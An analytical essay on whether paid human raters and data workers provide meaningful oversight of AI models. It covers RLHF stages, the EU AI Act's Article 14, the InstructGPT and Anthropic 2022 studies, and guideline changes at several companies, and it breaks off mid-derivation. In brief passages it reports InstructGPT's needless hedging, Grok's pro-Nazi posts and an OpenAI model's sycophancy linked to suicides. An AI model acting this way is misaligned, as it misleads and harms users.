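# Does heavy human labor in AI model development amount to meaningful oversight?

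## What work do people do in building a model, and what would make it oversight?

Data workers are people companies pay to write, label, compare, score or review the data used to train or test an AI model. Their judgments help determine how readily a chatbot refuses requests, how much it flatters users and when it adds warnings. The large language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude start out predicting text, and developers rely on a great deal of human judgment to turn such models into assistants that answer acceptably.

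The companies that sell this labor present it as essential to the technology. Foody (2026), who runs the data company Mercor, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, an announcement of new investment in the company, that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it." But human labor could be essential to a model without giving workers oversight of what it becomes, just as a bricklayer helps build a house without supervising its construction. Whether the labor amounts to oversight depends largely on what the workers can see and what they can change.

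### One prompt, from start to finish

A user might write, "I've decided to put my savings into my brother's restaurant. Help me write and tell him yes." The model could just write the letter, write it and add a word about the risk, or first ask how much the user can afford to lose. The choice is a small question of values about how far to respect a decision the user has already made and how much unrequested advice to give.

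In pre-training, the first stage, engineers gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjust the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that fix its behavior) until it predicts the next words well. The people who matter here are those who wrote the text for other purposes and the developer's staff, who choose and filter it. According to *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, paid labeling enters only at later stages. After pre-training, the model might answer the restaurant request with a letter, or might continue as though the request opened a forum thread about difficult brothers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that the model tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased ones.

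Next, workers write example answers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were doing this. They wrote requests that a user might plausibly make, then an ideal answer to each, then a rubric listing in detail the criteria an ideal answer meets. One task took hours. Katya's text then went to reviewers. Engineers train the model to imitate the approved examples. If the ideal reply to the restaurant request contains a sentence about lending to family, the model becomes slightly more likely to write such sentences in response to that request and similar ones.

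Once the model can answer prompts, raters compare its replies. A rater reads the guidelines, then reads two or more replies to the same prompt and picks one. The replies might be a warm letter to the brother and the same letter with a suggestion to look at the accounts first. The rater passes on only that choice, sometimes with a score or a comment. If several raters judge the same replies, engineers combine their choices, for instance by majority.

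Some of the prompts come from real users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. One aim is to make the chatbot less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear, which is the concern in the restaurant example. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

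The data workers take no part in the next two steps. Engineers first train a second model, the reward model, on the accumulated comparisons, using a formula that turns many pairwise choices into a single score. The reward model can score any reply, including replies to prompts that no rater ever saw. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the main model produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the reward model has learned from the comparisons to give higher scores to replies that mention risk, the finished model may mention risk to people no rater had in mind, perhaps someone opening an ordinary savings account.

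Coyne notes that one popular variant, Direct Preference Optimization, trains on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. In other pipelines, an AI model makes the comparisons by following written principles. Rubrics have also replaced some of the comparisons. A model can practice writing software by trial and error because running the program tests whether it works. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total, according to 凤凰网, to write down what counts as good work. A worker who writes a rubric sets a standard for many replies but may never see any of them.

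Near the end of development, and sometimes earlier, testers try to make the model misbehave, which is called adversarial testing. A tester might change the brother to a stranger the user met online last week and see whether the model helps send the money. The tester gives the developer a record of the prompt and the failure, and the developer decides whether to retrain the model, add a filter or accept the problem. In the evaluation before release, people write test questions and scoring criteria, check the model's answers against them and report the totals. Mercor sells this service as well as training data. The developer's management weighs the totals against its other concerns and decides whether to release the model. After release, the process starts again with conversations from actual users, as in Project Lily.

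At every step, data workers supply material for someone else's decision. Their work can still be oversight, since auditors also report findings and leave the action to others, but whether it is depends largely on what the developer is required to do with the material.

### Who works for whom

Developers usually reach workers through at least one other company. The developer commissions a project from a vendor, which finds, manages and pays the workers, sometimes through yet another firm. Katya answered an advertisement from a company called Crossing Hurdles, landed on a Mercor page, interviewed with an AI named Melvin, and then produced data for a developer whom the managers called only "the client". In an older example, Scale AI, whose clients include OpenAI and Meta, ran labeling work in Kenya through a subsidiary, Remotasks. Privacy International, which takes this example from a 2023 investigation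 by The Verge, adds that people have speculated about a similar link between the vendor Surge AI and the platform DataAnnotation.tech.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on contractors whose job is to review other contractors' work. A rater's choice may therefore pass through a fellow contractor and then the vendor before anybody at the developer handles it.

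According to an internal document that Cox obtained in September 2026, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Foody's announcement in November put Mercor's "network" at more than five million experts, but 30,000 is only 0.6 percent of that, so the network is mostly a register of people the company could call on.

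Mercor's finances suggest that most of its contractors work part-time. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of AI models, and pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document reported on by The Information, as relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million. Spread over 26 weeks and 30,000 people, that is about $525 per person per week, or less than twelve hours' work at $45 an hour, the lowest rate in Katya's advertisement. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures don't cover quite the same months and pay varies a lot by specialty. Mercor is also just one vendor, and its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI.

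Privacy International separates generic labelers, many of them in countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela, from subject specialists such as doctors and lawyers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the better-paid tier includes professionals going through layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a full-time job elsewhere, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who face a bad job market. Some workers draw boxes around pedestrians, but a lawyer who rates legal answers may well know more about the subject than anyone on the team that trains on the ratings. Part of this workforce therefore has enough expertise for oversight, though oversight requires more than expertise.

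### What European law means by human oversight

"Human oversight" is a legal term in the European Union's AI Act. *Article 14*, in the current text on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. It can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

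The article requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be free to disregard or reverse the output and have a stop button or something similar. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for fields such as law enforcement and migration. These requirements bring to mind a bank employee who reviews a credit system's refusal and can overturn it.

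Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (listed in Annex III) and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by EU safety law (Annex I). The legislators gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonized standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

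Even in 2028, Article 14 will not decide whether training labor is oversight. Its duties concern high-risk systems in use, while the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind most raters help to train, in a separate chapter. Under Article 14, oversight measures "built" into a system before sale must let people oversee it while it runs. Human-rated training does not seem to qualify, because a rater who finished work months earlier cannot stop or reverse anything the system does. So a company could not meet its duty under Article 14 by pointing to its raters. The legislators were regulating a different stage, and they left open whether raters exercise control over a model's values.

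### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general test. It treats "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, and starts from the premise that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it and the person can carry it out, knows enough to choose it, and wants to. The paper makes each of these a condition of effective oversight.

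- **Causal power** is the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world". A mere observer lacks it. So does anyone who has only a "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button, or a job in which others by default take no account of what the person does. How much power is enough varies. Someone working next to a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for software that recommends university applicants it might do if staff can overrule a recommendation and report the fault.
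- **Epistemic access** is "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control** means that the overseer "can decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and follow through. Lack of sleep can destroy it. So can tedium: Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
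- **Fitting intentions** are those that suit the role, here the intention to reduce risks while giving other people's interests their due. A racist who oversees an admissions system and overrides it to keep out applicants of color may have the other three conditions in full.

Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets all four conditions. On their account, the first three together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a surplus of one condition can't make up for the lack of another. An expert who sees precisely what is wrong with a model but cannot get anyone to change it is not an effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues do allow for degrees, since "effective" means effective enough for the context. They leave open how much is enough, which will matter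 for data workers, who usually have partial knowledge.

Sterz and colleagues wrote these conditions for people who oversee AI systems, and do not themselves apply them to the people who produce training data. Their paper offers some support for doing so. They call their definition "broad enough to be applied to many roles along the AI pipeline", and their idea of oversight includes influence at various points in a system's life, including the adjustment of parameters. But they admit that their account is better for judging whether oversight is effective than whether something is oversight at all. Someone could fairly object that raters who were never meant to oversee a model should not be judged as failed overseers. But once a company presents its raters as the human check on its models, it is reasonable to ask whether they are in a position to check them.

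The rater comparing the two letters to the brother would have causal power if preferring the more cautious letter changed how the model treats such requests. Epistemic access would mean knowing how the model treats them now and how the preference would affect that. Self-control would require the time and freedom to think the choice through. Fitting intentions are harder to judge because they depend on the role. A rater who faithfully applies guidelines that seem mistaken has the intentions that suit a rater, but it is much less clear whether they would suit an overseer.

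### One rater or the whole workforce

The main objection to this argument is that it assesses data workers individually, when the workforce as a whole may meet the four conditions even if no single worker does. Electorates choose governments and juries can convict by majority, although no single voter or juror can do so alone.

One contractor whom Cox interviewed had rated responses for various AI companies, and sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is an admission of powerlessness as an individual, but it counts somewhat in the system's favor if the raters are considered as a group, because a good check should withstand one saboteur.

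Sterz and colleagues allow for the collective reading. They omit group responsibility from their definition for simplicity and note that one could add it. Coyne goes further, but about authority rather than effectiveness. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority over a model, but that a group might have some, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to be bound by it. Coyne adds that people can have authority over a developer that hires and instructs them, just as independent agencies supervise the governments that set them up. The argument seems sound, but its two requirements are demanding. Coyne concedes that developers seldom give such consent explicitly, and a vendor that recruits through job advertisements, from people who need the money, does not draw a representative sample of the population.

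Some of the four conditions are also easier than others for raters to meet as a group. Together they have causal power, since the reward model couldn't exist without their comparisons, which largely determine what it rewards. Knowledge is harder. Pooling answers can cancel out independent mistakes, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows, but if no rater knows how the trained model behaves, the group doesn't either. Self-control and intention are harder still, because a group needs some way to form a view and act on it. Jurors deliberate and legislators propose motions, but raters who work separately, perhaps for different vendors, and whose answers are combined only in a database the developer controls, have no obvious equivalent.

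People who answer an opinion poll together fully determine its result, but this does not give them oversight of the government that commissioned it, which can act on the result, ask again in different words, or ignore it. Similarly, showing that many people shaped a model is not enough to show that they collectively exercised oversight. The most telling evidence would be a case in which the workforce's pooled judgment went against what the developer wanted and prevailed.

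A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. A developer may treat disagreement among raters, or a run of bad scores, as a warning and act on it. The workers would then be detecting problems, possibly very well, but the oversight would come from whoever reads the warnings and has the power to respond. Even to detect problems, the workers must be able to tell the developer something it did not already think, and that depends on what it has asked them to judge.

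## Whose judgment do the instructions ask workers to give?

Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer whichever letter to the brother better respects the user's decision. A rater who expects the user to lose the money could give either the answer the guidelines call for or the one the rater believes. Developers rarely say explicitly which they want. If they want the guidelines' answer, they can learn from the rating that a reply departs from their policy, but not that the policy is wrong.

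### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play and argues that developers often mix them up. In the simplest, extension, raters apply the designers' views about how the model should behave, because the designers don't have time to judge every reply themselves. A good rater guesses what the designers would have said. If the designers disagree with a rating, they have no reason to let it stand, because they only wanted the rater to reproduce their own opinion.

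Raters can also provide evidence when they know something the designers don't. This may be a plain fact, such as whether a drug dose is safe, or a fact about a community, such as whether its members would find a word insulting. Designers can reject this evidence, but they need a reason, and it would be irrational to ignore it just because they expected something else.

In Coyne's "mini-legislature", raters serve as authorities, so a rating counts because of who gave it. If a representative sample of the public chose the letter with the warning, that would be a reason to train the model accordingly, even if the developer was still convinced that the plain letter was better.

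Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting raters | People likely to judge as the designers would; remove those who diverge too much | Experts for questions of fact; for a community's opinions, a representative group or people who know it well | A random or representative sample of the public |
| Instructing them | Ask which reply best fits company policy | Ask what they know to be true, or what most people would think | Ask what the system should be able to produce |
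| Checking them | Compare their answers with the designers' and with each other's | For facts, compare raters with each other; for opinions, expect them to differ | Expect them to differ |
| Combining answers | Take the majority answer and treat the rest as noise | Majority for facts; the whole spread of answers for opinions | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

The row on checking is especially useful to an outsider, because a company's checks are easier to find out about than its intentions. On questions of value, a developer that grades raters against its own staff's answers is using the raters as an extension of its staff, whatever it calls them. On an arithmetic problem, the staff member's answer may simply be the right one. A developer that wants to learn what the public thinks should expect disagreement, and loses information if it removes the raters who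 dissent.

The same judgment cannot serve as both extension and authority, a combination Coyne calls "flatly inconsistent". Raters have authority only if they are independent of the designers, and extension reduces that independence because designers choose people who already agree with them, train them on worked examples, and override them when they disagree. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the rater has to both match the designer's preferences and get the facts right. They are compatible when the designer wants the model to get the facts right, and so has good reason to hire people who know them. Evidence and authority fit together better, as they do in a jury, which we respect partly because it tends to find the truth and partly because nobody handpicked its members to get a result.

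A developer can still use different roles for different questions, as Coyne recommends, with a separate process for each quality the model should have. But if it recruits raters for their agreement, it can't then present their judgment as the public's.

This matters for the argument that the workforce as a whole acts as a check. Suppose each rater agrees with the designers on 75 percent of comparisons, and that raters' disagreements are independent of one another. A majority of five such raters will then agree with the designers about 90 percent of the time. That is useful if the aim is to extend the designers' judgment to more comparisons, but it weakens the workforce as a check on the designers, because adding raters brings the pooled answer closer to what the designers already thought. Having more raters helps a workforce correct its employer only if the employer hasn't selected them for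 agreement.

### InstructGPT: the researchers' preferences

Two studies from 2022 show how much developers could differ in whose judgment they asked workers to give. Both are dated, and OpenAI, for example, used only about forty contractors at the time. But both studies describe their workforce in far more detail than companies usually do now.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described how OpenAI trained GPT-3, a text predictor, to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, after a four-part screening. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked several model replies to the same prompt, wrote their own replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The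 researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time and scored six out of seven on the written replies. These were soft cutoffs, and the final choice was subjective.

Once the work began, the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that, besides the labelers' preferences, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and through them to OpenAI's. They did not claim that they or their labelers were the right people to decide. Coyne classes the project as extension, which seems correct.

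Even so, the labelers' judgments weren't identical to the researchers' or to each other's. The labelers agreed among themselves 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 percent, so the screening evidently didn't produce a team of like-minded people. Because of cost, most comparisons went to only one contractor each. When that contractor's view was unusual, the researchers had no second opinion to compare it with and no record of a disagreement that might have been informative.

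Some evidence suggests that the resulting taste was not limited to the people OpenAI picked. The unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the excluded group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the labelers they were trained on. So a somewhat different team would probably have produced a similar model. But the unscreened labelers were comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3, which often failed to follow the instruction at all, so people with quite different values could agree that InstructGPT was better.

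OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data. When they evaluated the finished models, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The priorities differed because training a model to be harmless means deciding when it should refuse a request, and the researchers left those decisions for later work. A labeler who came across a useful but dangerous reply might therefore have had to favor it in the training data and mark it down in the evaluation, even if their own opinion of it had not changed.

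InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, for example, it listed factors that might affect the outcome instead of committing to an answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their instruction to labelers to reward epistemic humility, which the reward model then learned to favor. If they were right, a line of guidance from a few researchers affected the model's answers more than any one labeler could have.

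Coyne criticizes the InstructGPT instructions for vagueness. Asked to judge whether a reply is "helpful, truthful, and harmless", a labeler may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view, and different labelers will choose differently. Coyne calls this fragmentation and thinks it may partly explain why raters so often disagree. The criticism is a little too harsh on OpenAI, which defined all three words with examples in its instructions for the final evaluation and gave rules for trading them off. For instance, a labeler could rank a much more helpful reply higher if it was only slightly less truthful and the subject wasn't something like medicine or a loan application. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked labelers which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant. But it also told them to use their best judgment, which leaves open whose standard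 they should apply.

### Anthropic's 2022 study: the crowdworkers' intuitions

Anthropic took the opposite approach a month later. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" or "harmless" and simply let their crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit".

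Most of the data came from US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers chatted with the model about anything that could be done in text, and at each turn they picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model into doing harm and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers reviewed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 percent of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They banned a few workers who produced very poor data but did not select workers for agreement with anyone. They hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as intensive checking.

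The datasets in the study contain about 162,000 comparisons. If the same 20 workers made 80 percent of them, each made about 6,500. Such a worker would have had real influence over what counted as "helpful" in the model's training, far more than one contractor among ten thousand would.

When Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples, the two matched only about 63 percent of the time. Random choices between two replies would match half the time. The researchers called this agreement poor, and if the workers were meant to apply the researchers' judgment, it would be close to failure. If the workers were meant to provide evidence from their own judgment, the figure is harder to interpret, because a disagreement may be a mistake or may reflect something the researchers had missed. Some were clearly mistakes. The researchers had told workers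 that "lying isn't helpful", yet workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. Nobody sorted the other disagreements into errors and insights, so we can't tell from the study how much the workers knew that the researchers didn't.

Coyne classes this study as evidence, and faults it for a Slack channel in which, on his reading, researchers discussed hard cases with workers and so diluted the workers' judgment with their own. But in describing how they recruited and managed the workers, Bai and colleagues say the channel was meant to ensure fair pay and let workers report problems. Workers used it to point out that one set of models responded slowly, and Anthropic raised their pay to make up for it.

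A better reason to doubt the workers' independence is that Anthropic never asked them to make the most important choice, which was how much helpfulness to give up for safety. Bai and colleagues observed that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, since a model that is too worried about harm stops being useful. They collected judgments about the two separately and then trained on a mixture. A worker with the restaurant request could have decided that mentioning the risk made the letter more helpful, or that it was an irritating extra. But even in this design, the freer of the two, workers decided only what the words meant, while the researchers influenced the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness through how much of each kind of data they collected and how they mixed it.

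OpenAI's approach looks closer to what became usual. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of the method, describes two standard criteria for screening labelers, agreement with each other and agreement with experts. It says developers use the second to keep only labelers who agree closely with the experts. Whether this makes labelers an extension of the developer's judgment depends on who the experts are. It does when a member of the developer's policy team checks their answers about politics, because that tests whether they conform to the developer's views. When a doctor checks their medical answers, the screening tests their knowledge.

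### What happens when a company changes the guidelines

Several companies have revised or tightened their guidelines in ways that greatly changed what counts as a good answer or a good rating. If workers were giving their own judgment, new guidelines would make little difference to it.

In December 2024, Google changed its instructions for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, who rate replies from its chatbot Gemini. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), citing TechCrunch, reports that Google had previously told them to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Google now told them not to skip such prompts, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't know. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to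 review AI responses*, they could still skip a task only if the prompt or reply was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms. "I thought the point of skipping was to increase accuracy," one contractor wrote in an internal message. In 2022, OpenAI had generally told its labelers to skip what they weren't qualified to judge.

Under the old rule, Google asked raters for judgments only where those judgments could serve as evidence. Under the new rule, someone with no medical training can end up rating a reply about a rare heart condition. Google replied that raters "provide valuable feedback on style, format, and other factors", which is partly fair, because a layperson can judge well whether other laypeople could follow an explanation. But a clear, well-organized reply that is wrong could earn a good score that someone later reads as a sign of accuracy.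 The contractor's note prevents this only if Google uses it to separate scores for clarity from evidence of accuracy.

Google's spokesperson also told TechCrunch that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", but in aggregate help the company measure how well its systems work. That makes the rule look less dangerous, but if raters only measure Gemini, they aren't steering it, and any oversight lies with the people who read the measurements. The spokesperson ruled out only direct impact, so the ratings could still have a good deal of indirect influence and may not be harmless.

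Google had been relaxed about expertise before. Under the guidelines for Bard, as Gemini was then called, contractors graded some replies from what they already knew or a quick web search, and were told they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* notes that one example in the training documents concerned the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of a question on which raters should act as evidence, because a right answer exists and the designers are no better placed to know it.

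The instructions at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were more openly political. Business Insider obtained documents that xAI gave to its "AI tutors", the workers who rate and correct the chatbot Grok. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* (July 2025) reports that xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, which draws on the same outlet, adds that reviewers were to challenge Grok's replies on feminism and socialism. The onboarding documents also told tutors that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

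Formally, the tutor decides when only one side has merit, but the employer has already named the ideology to look for, so the tutor knows which mistakes the employer worries about most. A tutor who thinks a feminist reply is correct must either treat it as suspect or depart from the instructions. This work is an extension of the employer's judgment, although Musk describes the aim as seeking truth, which would call for evidence. Snoswell argues that xAI is unusual mainly in how easily outsiders can see its preferences, since other developers also write manuals of the ethical positions they favor. Snoswell mainly suspects that the pro-Nazi posts that made Grok notorious that month came from the system prompt, a set of instructions that xAI adds before every conversation and could change without asking any tutor.

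At Apple, the dispute is over whether the guidelines changed in any important way. Politico compared the guidelines that about 200 workers at the vendor Transperfect in Barcelona had used since 2024 with a version from March 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, the newer version dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza and Taiwan, among other subjects, to a list of sensitive topics. Apple said the claim that it had shifted its approach was "completely false", but did not deny the particular edits. Transperfect's co-chief executive said the company had received more than 70 updates in a year, none of which changed the policy.

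Perhaps none of the updates dictated what a model should say, just as calling vaccines a sensitive topic doesn't dictate what to say about them. But 70 updates a year is more than one a week, and a worker who has to keep up with them is learning to follow somebody else's thinking. A rater's opinion of vaccines presumably didn't change between February and March, so if the ratings changed, it was because the instructions did.

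Guidelines can also leave out a worker's judgment by never asking for it. In September 2026, 404 Media reported on contractors who rate image edits by Microsoft's Copilot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), the contractor sees a user's request, the uploaded picture and two edited versions, and picks the better one. The criteria are whether the edit follows the request, leaves the rest of the picture alone and has visible flaws, as well as its overall quality. Many of the requests are sexual and, in one worker's words, "dubiously consensual". Contractors discussed prompts to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, and one wrote "I recoiled" about being shown pro-anorexia content.

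None of the four criteria concerns whether Copilot should have made the edit. Microsoft may deal with that elsewhere, through filters or separate reviewers. But in this task, a contractor who finds a request degrading and follows the criteria will choose the version that carries it out more neatly. The form has no place to record the contractor's objection, even though it is the kind of moral judgment one would want from an overseer.

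OpenAI's current instructions leave somewhat more room for workers' own judgment. A guide for the contractors on Project Lily, which Cox saw, calls for replies that grasp what the user wants, help accurately, and are "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves contractors partly to decide how warm is appropriate. They must also escalate tasks with "potential safety concerns", so they can report a concern separately from the score. OpenAI wants the judgment to come from a person. Its rules forbid contractors to use ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly or even AI detectors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). The ban doesn't settle which role the contractors have, because a company could impose it either to get independent evidence or to make sure people apply the company's own standard rather than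 repeat the habits of the model they are supposed to correct.

### Agency laundering

Companies are free to use raters as an extension of themselves, but it becomes a problem when they describe the arrangement as something else. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can lead to something like what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham named "agency laundering". A developer launders agency when it has raters carry out its own decisions and then credits the raters with them, much as a money launderer passes money through a respectable business to hide its source. If the model does harm, the experts or the public then seem to share the responsibility, though the developer kept nearly all of the control.

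The model might write the letter to the brother without any warning, and the family might complain after the restaurant fails. The developer could reply that thousands of people from all walks of life taught the model how to handle questions about money. That may be true, but if the company's staff wrote the rule about respecting the user's decision and dropped the raters who kept preferring a warning, those people were applying a decision the company had already made.

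None of the cases above is a clear example. Ouyang and colleagues said whose preferences they were using. Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers much of the freedom they said the workers had. Google played down its raters' influence. Snoswell accuses Musk of claiming objectivity while building in opinions, which is misleading in a related way, but Musk credits truth rather than the tutors. The risk is greater with broad claims about "human feedback" or, like Foody's, about the human expertise behind AI, because such claims fit all three roles equally well. A developer making such a claim could remove most of the doubt by disclosing how often its staff overrule raters and whether raters lose work for disagreeing with the guidelines.

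### Is a rater like an inspector?

A defender of current practice could accept all this and still argue that raters who consistently apply good guidelines provide oversight, just as food safety inspectors do. An inspector doesn't write the hygiene code and may privately think parts of it are silly, and a good inspector reaches the same verdict as any other trained inspector would. Hygiene inspection is still clearly a form of oversight.

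Coyne offers two considerations in the defender's favor. First, a company has a legitimate interest in how its model responds to people, for its reputation and perhaps as a matter of free speech. Second, extension keeps responsibility with the designers, who make the decisions and take the blame for them, whereas evidence and authority spread the blame, possibly until nobody has to answer for the harm.

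The comparison with restaurant inspectors shows that workers can oversee something without having chosen the standard. But the hygiene code binds the restaurant because somebody else wrote it. The restaurant can't revise the code every week, hire only inspectors who share the chef's opinions, or stay open despite a bad report. A developer can do all of these things with its raters and their guidelines. It can even have an AI model apply the rules instead of people, as when it writes a constitution for the model to use.

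Raters who work as an extension of the developer are like the quality inspectors a car manufacturer employs. The inspectors check each car against the manufacturer's specification and catch real defects. If they can stop the assembly line, they have effective oversight of whether the cars match the design, but not of the design itself. If the design puts the fuel tank in a dangerous place, every car still passes. Similarly, these raters may be a real check on whether a model does what its developer intended. That work is worth doing well, because engineers can't tell how a model will behave from its billions of parameters, so someone has to examine what it does. But the raters do this on the company's behalf, so their work isn't a check on the company.

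How much this matters depends on the question. Coyne would give the public a binding say on politically contested matters, and a developer would need something like a representative panel to do that. He mostly leaves style to the company, since no tone is objectively correct and outsiders have little standing to complain. That may give the company too much freedom, because flattery is largely a matter of tone, and Cox notes that, according to various lawsuits, an excessively sycophantic OpenAI model contributed to several suicides. A contractor who now decides whether a reply is "appropriately warm" is judging both style and safety, by a standard that OpenAI wrote.

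## How much does a worker's rating change the finished model?

When a contractor decides which of two replies is more "appropriately warm", the developer adds one comparison to a very large set. Whether that decision affects the model depends on how training uses the comparison. The standard formulas give the exact effect in a simplified case, where a single rater usually changes the model very little but a modest majority can determine its behavior almost completely. The formulas apply only where ratings feed into training, and Google, for one, says its raters' scores don't do so directly.

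### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how developers apply it to language models. Every reply has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

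P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns the gap between two replies' scores into the probability that the higher-scoring reply wins. Replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that leads by 1 wins about 73 percent of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins about 88 percent.

Raters supply choices rather than scores, so engineers have to work backwards. They adjust the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss over all the comparisons:

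loss = −Σ ln σ(r(chosen reply) − r(rejected reply))

A comparison adds a lot to the loss if the reward model scored the rejected reply well above the chosen one, and almost nothing if it scored the chosen reply well above the rejected one. Training on each comparison therefore raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's, and does so more strongly if the reward model had given the rater's choice a low probability.

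In the restaurant example, let A be the plain letter to the brother and B the letter that suggests looking at the accounts first. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A, and the reward model has reached the point where it gives A a 60 percent chance of winning. Each of the 60 choices for A still pushes the gap up with a force of 0.4, the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice. Each of the 40 choices for B pushes it down with a force of 0.6. Both sides add up to 24, so the gap stays where it is. In general, if k of n raters choose A, the fitted probability is k/n and the gap is

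r(A) − r(B) = ln(k / (n − k))

With 60 of 100 raters for A, the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.405. If one of those 60 switches to B, the gap falls by a tenth, to ln(59/41), or 0.364. The effect on users is a separate measure, because they see only how often the finished model writes each letter.

### From scores to behavior

In the reinforcement learning stage, engineers train the main model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as

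maximize E[r(reply)] − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

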